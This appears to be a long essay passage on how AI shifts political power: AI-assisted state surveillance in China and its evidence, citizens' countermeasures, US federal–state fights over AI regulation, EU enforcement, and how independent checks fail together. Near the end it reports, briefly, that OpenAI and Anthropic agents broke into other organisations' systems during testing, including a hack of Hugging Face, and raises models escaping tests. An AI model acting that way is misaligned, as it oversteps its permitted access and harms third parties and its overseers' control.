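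These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation evidently doesn't win lasting support, though repeated conversations might. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and none of these experiments compared AI with a trusted colleague. One early Nazi recalled thinking the party was a group of criminals until he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he respected was one of its local leaders.

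### Organising without members

Some organisations already did without active members before AI. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol described how American federations with thousands of local chapters gave way to advocacy groups run by professionals from head offices. Supporters sent money but seldom met. Yet these groups could still win lawsuits and change laws. Skocpol objected that ordinary people got less practice in politics and less say over what was done in their name.

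With good AI software and a donor, two people could examine every planning decision a city makes, appeal against the unlawful ones and tell the affected residents. That would put pressure on the city and might do a lot of good. But the pressure would depend on courts that hear the appeals and officials who obey the judgments, and a government can raise court fees, narrow the right to sue or respond with its own software. The group would also lose a connection to the people it claims to protect, because it would not need their work or subscriptions, and they could do nothing to correct it.

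Pressure that doesn't rely on the state's cooperation usually comes from many people withholding something, such as their labour or their fares. In the Montgomery bus boycott, AI could have written the leaflets and probably scheduled the car pool better than the organisers did, but it couldn't have replaced the riders, whose refusal to take the bus deprived the company of fares. If AI replaces a union's members at work, they will have less labour to withhold, however well software runs the union, though they will still have votes and money to spend.

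Members who are still needed may also be less prepared to make decisions together if software has done all the organising. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compared the American civil rights movement with later protests that grew through social media, such as Istanbul's Gezi Park protest in 2013. The later protesters could fill a square within days, but they often had no agreed way to choose negotiators or change tactics. The earlier movement had spent years on tedious organising, through which its members learned to make decisions together. Her cases don't prove that easier organising always has this effect, and organisers could use the time they save to get to know their members.

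Much therefore depends on which jobs an association hands over to AI. A union that uses AI to translate its meetings can include people who used to sit through them in silence. If it replaces its shop stewards with a chatbot, members may get faster answers about their overtime pay, but the union will lose the people who know which of their colleagues would strike.

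## State surveillance and the tools citizens have against it

A shop steward's knowledge of who would join a strike is equally useful to a union and to a government that wants to stop protests before they start. Secret police used to get such knowledge from informers. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 staff and roughly 180,000 informers, together one for every 60 inhabitants. The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the term *legibility* for how easily an authority can observe and record what people do. AI makes people more legible at much lower cost, but citizens can also use it to examine what officials do or to keep their own affairs private.

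### How watching becomes control

To turn surveillance into control, a government has to collect records, identify the people in them, predict what those people will do, and punish or reward some of them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, gives an example from China, where petitioners travel to a provincial capital or Beijing to complain about local officials. The police keep a list of people they consider a threat to stability, and ticket offices scan every traveller's identity card. When a petitioner on the list books a ticket, the system notifies the petitioner's local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

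This system, which an official described to Xu in 2015, needed very little AI. It identified travellers by their cards and based its predictions on a list. AI matters more when people have not shown a card and are not on a list.

| Step | Who did it before | What AI can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Informers, and officers who opened letters | Transcribe calls, translate messages and watch camera footage | Installing and repairing equipment |
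| Identification | Officers comparing photographs | Match a face to a database | Checking doubtful matches |
| Prediction | Analysts reading files | Rank people by their contacts, travel and posts | Deciding what counts as a threat |
| Punishment or reward | Police, employers and local officials | Block a ticket or a payment | Visiting or arresting someone |

*The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how China's authorities use language models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. The Human Rights Foundation (2025), which campaigns against dictatorships, supported the research. According to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview about the research, ASPI's researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang,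 and the model described people holding signs with "incorrect statements".

Companies whose models people try to use for surveillance also provide some evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users, some apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring systems. One wanted a tool to scan social media for political and religious content, and another wanted a model to warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs arriving in an area. OpenAI banned both users but could not verify that any government body had used the social media tool. The requests are stronger evidence that officials or their contractors want such systems than that they already have them.

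### Why better information can mean less welfare

Xu's theory explains why a dictator would want to know individual citizens' opinions. A successful protest needs a few determined organisers and many moderately dissatisfied people to follow them. A government that cannot identify the organisers may keep everyone fairly content by paying for welfare and public services. Once it can identify the organisers, arresting them may be cheaper. Paying the organisers to stay quiet is a poor alternative, because they are expensive to win over and may protest anyway.

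Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has a million people, 100 of whom could organise a protest. Welfare that keeps the city quiet costs 1 per person, or 1,000,000 in total, and detaining someone costs 100. Software flags 90 of the organisers, enough to prevent a protest, but also flags 1% of everyone else. The police would have to detain 10,089 people, at a cost of 1,008,900, so welfare is slightly cheaper. If better software wrongly flags only 0.1%, the police detain about 1,090 people and the cost falls to 109,000. Detention is then much cheaper for the government than welfare, even though more than nine in ten of the detainees are not organisers.

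Surveillance can reduce the threat of revolt and so weaken the implicit checks that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even while the ruler still needs people's work and taxes.

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare how they changed. In about 40 prefectures that finished the first phase early, county governments' spending on public security rose 11.6% more than elsewhere. The difference was 3.6% under a second method, which controlled for past spending. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

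The later phase added cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts. Between 2006 and 2017, police in places with the new cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than police in other places. The average was only 0.13, so the number of political prisoners nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, as the theory predicts. By 2017 the gap in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but the data cannot show which.

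### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether surveillance prevented unrest. They combined nearly three million Chinese procurement contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

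It is harder to establish whether the AI worked, because the police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which the police cannot control. When protests are breaking out around the country, the weather affects whether one happens in a particular place. They found that weather favourable to unrest had a quarter less effect where the police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. If such weather would usually add eight incidents, it would add six there. Where the police had also bought many cameras, the weather's effect fell by half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

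This evidence is good but not overwhelming, because the reduction of a quarter was significant at the 5% level in only two of four versions of the test and at the 10% level in the other two. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason China's government is stable. They also found that the purchases helped the sellers. Within two years of a first police contract following unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for private customers. Government spending on political control can therefore fund technology unrelated to politics, and the government then has better technology to buy.

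*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, helps to explain why cameras alone did so little. It used 8.2 million street images to map cameras and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protests only within 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a little further away. Facial recognition was associated with fewer protests across a whole city, especially where there were many cameras. Cities that buy it may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the weather test, but both studies suggest that facial recognition matters more than cameras alone.

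That result complicates a central idea in surveillance studies. In the eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that people in this position begin to police themselves. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance in China encourages people to obey everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. Facial recognition doesn't depend on anyone feeling watched, because the police can use it to find an organiser who has forgotten about the cameras.

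Surveillance can frighten citizens into silence, but it can also give them an opportunity to coordinate against the government if they have access to public information, according to Nandong's theoretical model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*. That gives rulers a reason for secrecy, and authoritarian governments largely conceal how intrusive their digital controls are, as Guo and Kostka note in *Knowing Is Disturbing*.

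### The people who carry out the orders

The state still needs people to visit an organiser at home. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each monitor the households in a small area and settle disputes there. Some skip their patrols or file careless reports, and a worker might do so on purpose to keep neighbours out of trouble. Their ability to do this had been a small, implicit check on the government.

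*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) reports that the sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 contracts and found that cities now also monitor the workers who patrol them. The workers carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell significantly in cities that introduced such systems. Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer people in the year after buying AI and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. So far AI has made the remaining staff easier to command but has not made them unnecessary, which would be a much larger change.

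### What citizens can do with their own tools

*Sousveillance*, a word the engineer Steve Mann coined from the French for "under", means watching those in authority from below. On 25 May 2020 a 17-year-old, Darnella Frazier, filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". Her video discredited that account, and in 2021 a jury convicted the officer of murder. AI may weaken such evidence, because an official can now claim more plausibly that a genuine video is fake, though several recordings from different phones are harder to dismiss.

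Open-source investigators use publicly available material, such as satellite images and social media posts. A missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Bellingcat's volunteer investigators used photographs and videos that passers-by had posted to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade, and an official international investigation reached the same conclusion in 2018. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder, but they have not served their sentences. AI can search far more footage than volunteers can, but it doesn't solve the problem of arresting suspects in another country.

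End-to-end encryption protects citizens by letting only the people in a conversation read its messages, not the company that carries them. The company may still know who contacted whom and when, which can be enough to map the members of a movement and their connections. Encryption also works better when everyone uses it, because if only dissidents used an encrypted app, having it on a phone would identify them.

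Governments can get round encryption by breaking into the phone. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with suspicious links and forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The researchers found that the links would have used flaws unknown to Apple to install spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group on his iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws within about ten days, which protected every iPhone owner who installed the update.

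Public records can reveal what no bystander filmed. After a Chicago police officer killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald in October 2014, the police said he had lunged at officers with a knife. The journalist Brandon Smith sued for the police dashcam video and won. It showed McDonald veering away from the officers. Prosecutors charged the officer with murder on the day the city released the video, 13 months after the shooting, and a jury convicted him in 2018. Many police forces now hold more footage than anybody could watch, so software that searches it could help journalists and defence lawyers, provided a court or a law gives them access to the files.

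### A success in Detroit and a failure in the App Store

Lawsuits can also change how the police use surveillance. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video. They held him for about 30 hours. He sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. Under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial-recognition match, and they had to review earlier cases in which they used the technology to obtain arrest warrants.

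In terms of the invented city, the settlement made the police bear some of the burden of false alarms. Williams needed lawyers willing to work on the case for years, a court that could enforce Detroit's promises, and enough information to know that software had caused his arrest. A person whom the software only places under closer watch may never learn that it did so.

A private company can withdraw some of the tools citizens use to monitor the state. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, from its app store after Pam Bondi, then attorney general, demanded it. Officials said the app put agents in danger. Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app for preserving videos of immigration arrests as possible evidence. The safety argument is much weaker for an archive of past events than for a map of where agents are now. ICEBlock's developer sued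 the officials in December 2025, arguing that they had violated his freedom of speech.

Apple removed the apps without a court order. Americans with iPhones get nearly all their apps from Apple's store, so its decision was enough to stop new users from joining. A government can put pressure on Apple in many ways, including tariffs and competition cases, while the users of a small app have no comparable leverage. Users can move to a website or decentralized software, but many of the less committed probably won't, and their videos would have been as useful as anyone's.

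### The contest over legibility

Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race". AGI would let a state analyse vast streams of data as they arrive, but it would also help people become harder to monitor, for which they could use intricate financial structures, new ways of communicating or synthetic identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce too much activity for anyone to follow. The state could respond with AI that handles the extra complexity, and the rules governing society might become more intricate as a result.

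Bullock and colleagues find both tendencies in the history of digital money. Electronic payments left records that cash had not, and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. Bitcoin then let people pay without using their names, although anyone can see every transaction. In 2022 American investigators used that public record to trace bitcoin worth about $3.6 billion from a theft six years earlier. Software in 2035 may be able to trace transactions that are too complex for today's software, and the authorities can keep the records until then.

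Privacy-enhancing technologies can limit what a state can read. Some let a computer analyse encrypted data without reading it. Others let people prove one fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing their date of birth. Bullock and colleagues accept that the police will sometimes need more information, and propose "authorized privacy piercing" under specific conditions. Such a system could be safer than today's databases if an independent judge authorises access, but in a country without independent judges it would give the state a single means of access to everybody's records.

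### How even the contest is

Surveillance is in one respect easier for citizens than for the state. A state that wants to prevent every protest must watch everyone, while citizens have far fewer officials to watch and may need to document only one serious abuse. But citizens can film only what they can see. They can use a phone to record an arrest in the street, but not an interrogation or the risk score that led to the arrest.

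The state operates on a far larger scale than citizens do. In one 2018 contract collected by Beraja and colleagues, the police of a single city in Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Not everyone can make their affairs harder to track, either. A rich family can divide its money among a dozen companies, but someone with one job and one bank account has little to rearrange. Neither can avoid facial recognition this way, since they can't change their faces.

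Computing power helps the state read and sort what it collects. Few associations could afford to do the same for a whole country, but citizens rarely need to. A newspaper can go through a few thousand hours of police video, particularly if it can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Encryption is the clearest case where more computing power doesn't help. A common type of key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need about ten million years to try them all.

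Governments can usually get data by ordering companies to help them. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that run networks to give the police technical help in criminal and national-security investigations. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British customers its strongest encryption for stored data, after newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access. Citizens can force a government to disclose information only through the government's own courts and records laws. Legal compulsion therefore gives governments a larger advantage over citizens than computing power does, and better software for citizens will not remove it.

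Timing also favours the state. Facial recognition seems to work largely by letting police find organisers before a protest begins, which leaves bystanders nothing to film. Exposure nearly always comes after the harm, and someone else must then act on it. In Detroit a court could do so. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, and in October 2025 an American judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The case took six years, and few of the users could have paid for it themselves.

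Mansoor had neither an independent court nor a large company on his side. The United Arab Emirates arrested him in March 2017, seven months after Citizen Lab published its findings, and in 2018 sentenced him to ten years in prison.

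## Federalism and competition between jurisdictions

In the right conditions, people may be safer under several governments than under one. The governments can restrain one another, people and companies can move away from a bad one, and one authority can step in where another has failed to act. The United Arab Emirates, which imprisoned Ahmed Mansoor, is a federation of seven emirates, but this did not help him because none of the seven rulers had a reason to take his side.

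### A double security

Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* that Americans had "a double security" because they had divided power between the federal government and the states, and then among the branches of each. He expected the two levels to control each other. For this to work, states need their own taxes, courts and officials. A state that lived on federal grants would depend on the government it is supposed to check, like a judge who depended on Congress for pay.

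States can also use their independence to oppress people. Southern states invoked their own authority to defend slavery and later segregation, and Montgomery ended bus segregation only when federal courts ruled against it. Madison had foreseen part of this problem in *Federalist No. 10*, arguing that a majority could oppress a minority more easily in a small territory, where fewer groups compete for power. The double security therefore requires that the federal government be able to correct the states, and that they be able to resist it.

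### Leaving and complaining

In "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout imagined towns that each offered a different mix of taxes and services. People would move to the town that suited them, so towns would have to offer what people wanted. He assumed there were many towns, that people knew the differences between them and could move freely, and that no town's decisions affected its neighbours. He also assumed everybody lived on dividends, so nobody had to stay near a job. AI could make that assumption more realistic if investments or government payments replaced wages, but a town has little reason to compete for residents who cost it more than they pay.

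The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and showed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways lost business to lorries but hardly improved, because the government covered their losses and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained most. In East Germany in 1989, by contrast, the flight of thousands through Hungary encouraged those who stayed to protest. A state that lived on income from AI would resemble the Nigerian railways, because it could lose its most dissatisfied citizens without losing much money.

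The political scientist Barry Weingast asked in 1995 when competition of this kind would stop governments from plundering their economies. He gave five conditions for what he called "market-preserving federalism":

1. There are at least two levels of government, each with defined powers.
2. Neither level can change that division on its own.
3. The lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
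4. Goods and money move freely among them.
5. Lower governments have to live within their means, without bailouts.

A province that stifles its businesses will then lose them to its neighbours and bear the loss itself. Weingast thought China met several of these conditions after 1978 because its provinces competed for investment, even though one party ruled the country. Competition between governments can protect investors without giving citizens political freedom.

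### Many authorities over one problem

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as "polycentric", meaning that many independent authorities with overlapping duties governed them. Reformers wanted to merge these authorities to avoid waste. Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, later compared police forces around Indianapolis and found that small suburban forces served their residents at least as well as the big city force served similar neighbourhoods. Larger organisations ran crime laboratories better.

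Under *polycentric governance*, if one regulator ignores a complaint, another with power over the same company can take it up, so nobody has to move to another jurisdiction. The authorities have to be independent enough to disagree, and a court or some other body has to settle conflicts between them. Each authority may also leave difficult jobs to the others.

### When one company pays the taxes

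Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region raises $10 billion a year from a million taxpayers who each pay $10,000. If 5% of them leave, it loses $0.5 billion a year, enough for its government to notice. If the region instead raised the whole $10 billion from one data-centre operator, it would lose almost no revenue when the same 50,000 people left, but all of it if the operator left.

| Who pays the $10 billion | Loss if 5% of residents leave | Loss if one operator leaves |
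|---|---|---|
| A million residents | $0.5 billion | None |
| Residents and one operator, half each | $0.25 billion | $5 billion |
| One operator | Almost none | $10 billion |
| Ten equal operators | Almost none | $1 billion |

Residents are in a weaker position if the government also spends money on them. If schools, roads and hospitals cost $8,000 a year per resident, the region funded by one operator saves $0.4 billion a year when 50,000 people leave. In the region that taxes residents, the same saving reduces the loss from their departure to $0.1 billion. Attracting ten operators instead of one makes the government less dependent on any single company, but it gives residents no more leverage.

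A data centre operator's threat to go elsewhere is strongest before it builds, because it can't move the building afterwards, though it can still install its next generation of chips in another place. A government that depends on a few such companies may still listen to voters, at least while elections are free and the existing companies have no better place to move to. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them, but in March 2025 its elected board ended developers' automatic right to build them in certain areas.

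### The race to the bottom

A common objection to competition between governments is that they will compete by lowering their standards. In 1933 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described how American states had attracted companies by relaxing their corporate laws, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The legal scholar Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state let managers cheat them, so states that wanted to attract companies would have to protect investors.

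Winter's reply works for investors, who can refuse to buy, but not for people who have no dealings with the company that harms them. Suppose a state could raise $1 billion in taxes by loosening its safety rules, but doing so would cause $10 billion of expected harm across the country, 3% of it to the state's own residents. The state would gain a net $0.7 billion, while the country would lose a net $9 billion.

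Competition between jurisdictions also depends on whether a rule applies to where a company works or to where it sells. A company can escape rules on its laboratory by moving it, but to escape rules on its products it must stop selling them where the rules apply. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that this lets the European Union (EU) set standards that companies follow worldwide, especially if making a separate European version is expensive. Companies do sometimes withhold products instead, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept Llama models that could interpret images out of the EU, saying that regulation there was unpredictable.

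### Washington's attempts to overrule the states

*Preemption* occurs when a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airlines, where Congress has forbidden states to regulate fares and routes. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry also want national rules to override many state AI laws, but Congress had not agreed to this by early December 2026.

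In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt to attach federal preemption of state laws to unrelated legislation also failed. By March 2026, Republicans were hoping to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

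In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law interferes unconstitutionally with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal rules or is otherwise illegal (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

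A lawsuit can pressure a state even if no judge rules on it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI used in decisions about jobs, education and health care. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to notify people. The lawsuit probably contributed, but legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025 after industry lobbying.

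The Justice Department has also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The EU began to apply a ban on such tools on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An American company may therefore have federal support against a state's rule and still have to obey a similar rule abroad.

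The most serious proposals in Congress offer federal regulation in exchange for preempting state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to admit independent auditors every six months and pay penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In July the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

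Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan now proposes a federal "floor", under which states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The president could still veto any bill that passes.

### What the states have done

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but none appear to have become public. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

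National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* counts Illinois's biometric and employment laws among the state rules that companies still face. Since 2008 Illinois residents have been able to sue a company that collects their face scans without consent, so enforcement doesn't depend on an official. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. In 2022 Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, settled another by agreeing to stop giving most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its database. Since January 2026 Illinois has also barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

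State officials have also used ordinary consumer law. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October each filed in their own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that they want local juries to hear the cases, and that the injunctions they seek could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Florida had already sued in June, and 15 states led by Iowa had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. No court has yet granted the injunctions, but to end the cases OpenAI would have to defeat or settle with each state that has sued.

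Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, like the president, who wants fewer state AI laws. This supports Madison's idea that officials will defend the powers of their own office, even against their allies, but only partly, because the framework the White House published in March would have left states free to enforce general consumer laws. The framework's main demand was that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

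### Texas and the power grid

Data-centre companies need grid connections, which Texas can withhold. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving new data-centre connections to the main Texas grid until they had audited every project in the queue. Companies had requested 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres. That was more than five times the state's record demand, though many of the projects were speculative, according to National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*.

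Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the state had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had answered. Once a grid connection depended on answering, 95% of the projects responded. Developers remain less willing to inform the public. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, asked developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. By 3 December, only six had said they were open to this.

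Regulators can refuse to connect a project that fails the audit, but Abbott's order set no standard for passing. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause might not cover sites outside ERCOT's territory or sites that generate all their own power. The state's environmental agency resumed issuing permits before ERCOT published its findings, which are due on 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX then received an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion project.

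Voters may have more effect than the audit. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data centres until legislators passed stricter laws. In a national NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. If Hinojosa keeps her promise after taking office in January, developers may look to other states, and their response will show how many of them need the Texas grid.

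### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents and access to models for testing, and order a company to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

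So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the office considered these insufficient. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her staff had learned of some from the press. The Commission has announced no fine or finding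 of a breach against either company.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that it applies, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Like the FAA before the Boeing crashes, the AI Office can impose a heavy penalty but has limited means of finding out when one is warranted.

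### Restrained or played off?

AI companies have lobbied Congress to preempt state laws with one national rule, which suggests that state laws on AI products do burden them and that they cannot easily play the states off against one another. xAI complained that Colorado's original law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it. Moving an office would not have helped, so xAI went to court. States have less leverage over data centres, which can serve customers from almost anywhere.

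These costs may fall hardest on small companies. Suppose that complying with each state's law costs $100,000 a year and 20 states have one. The total would be $2 million a year, which is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million but only 0.004% for one that takes in $50 billion. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

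This is a good argument for harmonising rules on ordinary AI products. It is much weaker against laws on frontier models, because California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The CCIA also claims preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

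A federal floor would prevent states from competing to have the weakest rules, while still letting them adopt stricter ones. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and says that courts can resolve conflicts between state and federal law in the usual way. Resolving those conflicts would not necessarily help a company subject to incompatible rules in two states. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws were "more protective", which is difficult when a law protects privacy at the expense of safety.

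Some defenders of state AI laws think the federal government should regulate AI too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general also asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

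The case for a national or international rule is strongest for development work inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when there was no new product that customers could refuse or a government could keep off its market. Only rules on development would clearly cover such a test. But a developer can escape one state's development rules more easily than its product rules. A national rule would be harder to escape, though a developer could still move some of its work abroad. Until Congress passes one, barring states from regulating development would leave development with less oversight than finished products.

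## How separate checks can fail together

A developer that avoids California's rules may still have to deal with the European Commission, its customers and its own researchers. Several weak checks can add up to strong protection, provided they don't all fail at once. Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear reactors have spent decades studying how safeguards fail together.

In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The plane had three separate hydraulic systems, so the pilots could still steer if one or two failed. But all three had pipes in the tail, and the breakup disabled them all. The crew steered to Sioux City by varying the power of the two remaining engines and crash-landed there, and 112 of the 296 people on board died. This was a *common-mode failure*, in which one shared cause makes several safeguards fail at once.

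Political checks can fail this way too. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, an emergency decree suspended freedom of the press and assembly in Germany and let the national government take over the states. By mid-July the government had dissolved the trade unions and banned every party except the Nazis. Newspapers, unions, parties and state governments were separate organisations, but they all depended on legal rights that the government could suspend.

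### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a country has five checks on its government, each with a 10% chance of failing when people need it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000. The *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, divides each check's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from a cause that disables every check at once, and the rest come from problems particular to that check. If β is a tenth, the shared cause strikes with probability 0.01, and each check fails on its own with probability 0.09. The chance that all five fail is then about

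0.01 + 0.09⁵ = 0.010006

or once in 100. Total failure has become a thousand times more likely, although each check is as reliable as before.

| Number of checks | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

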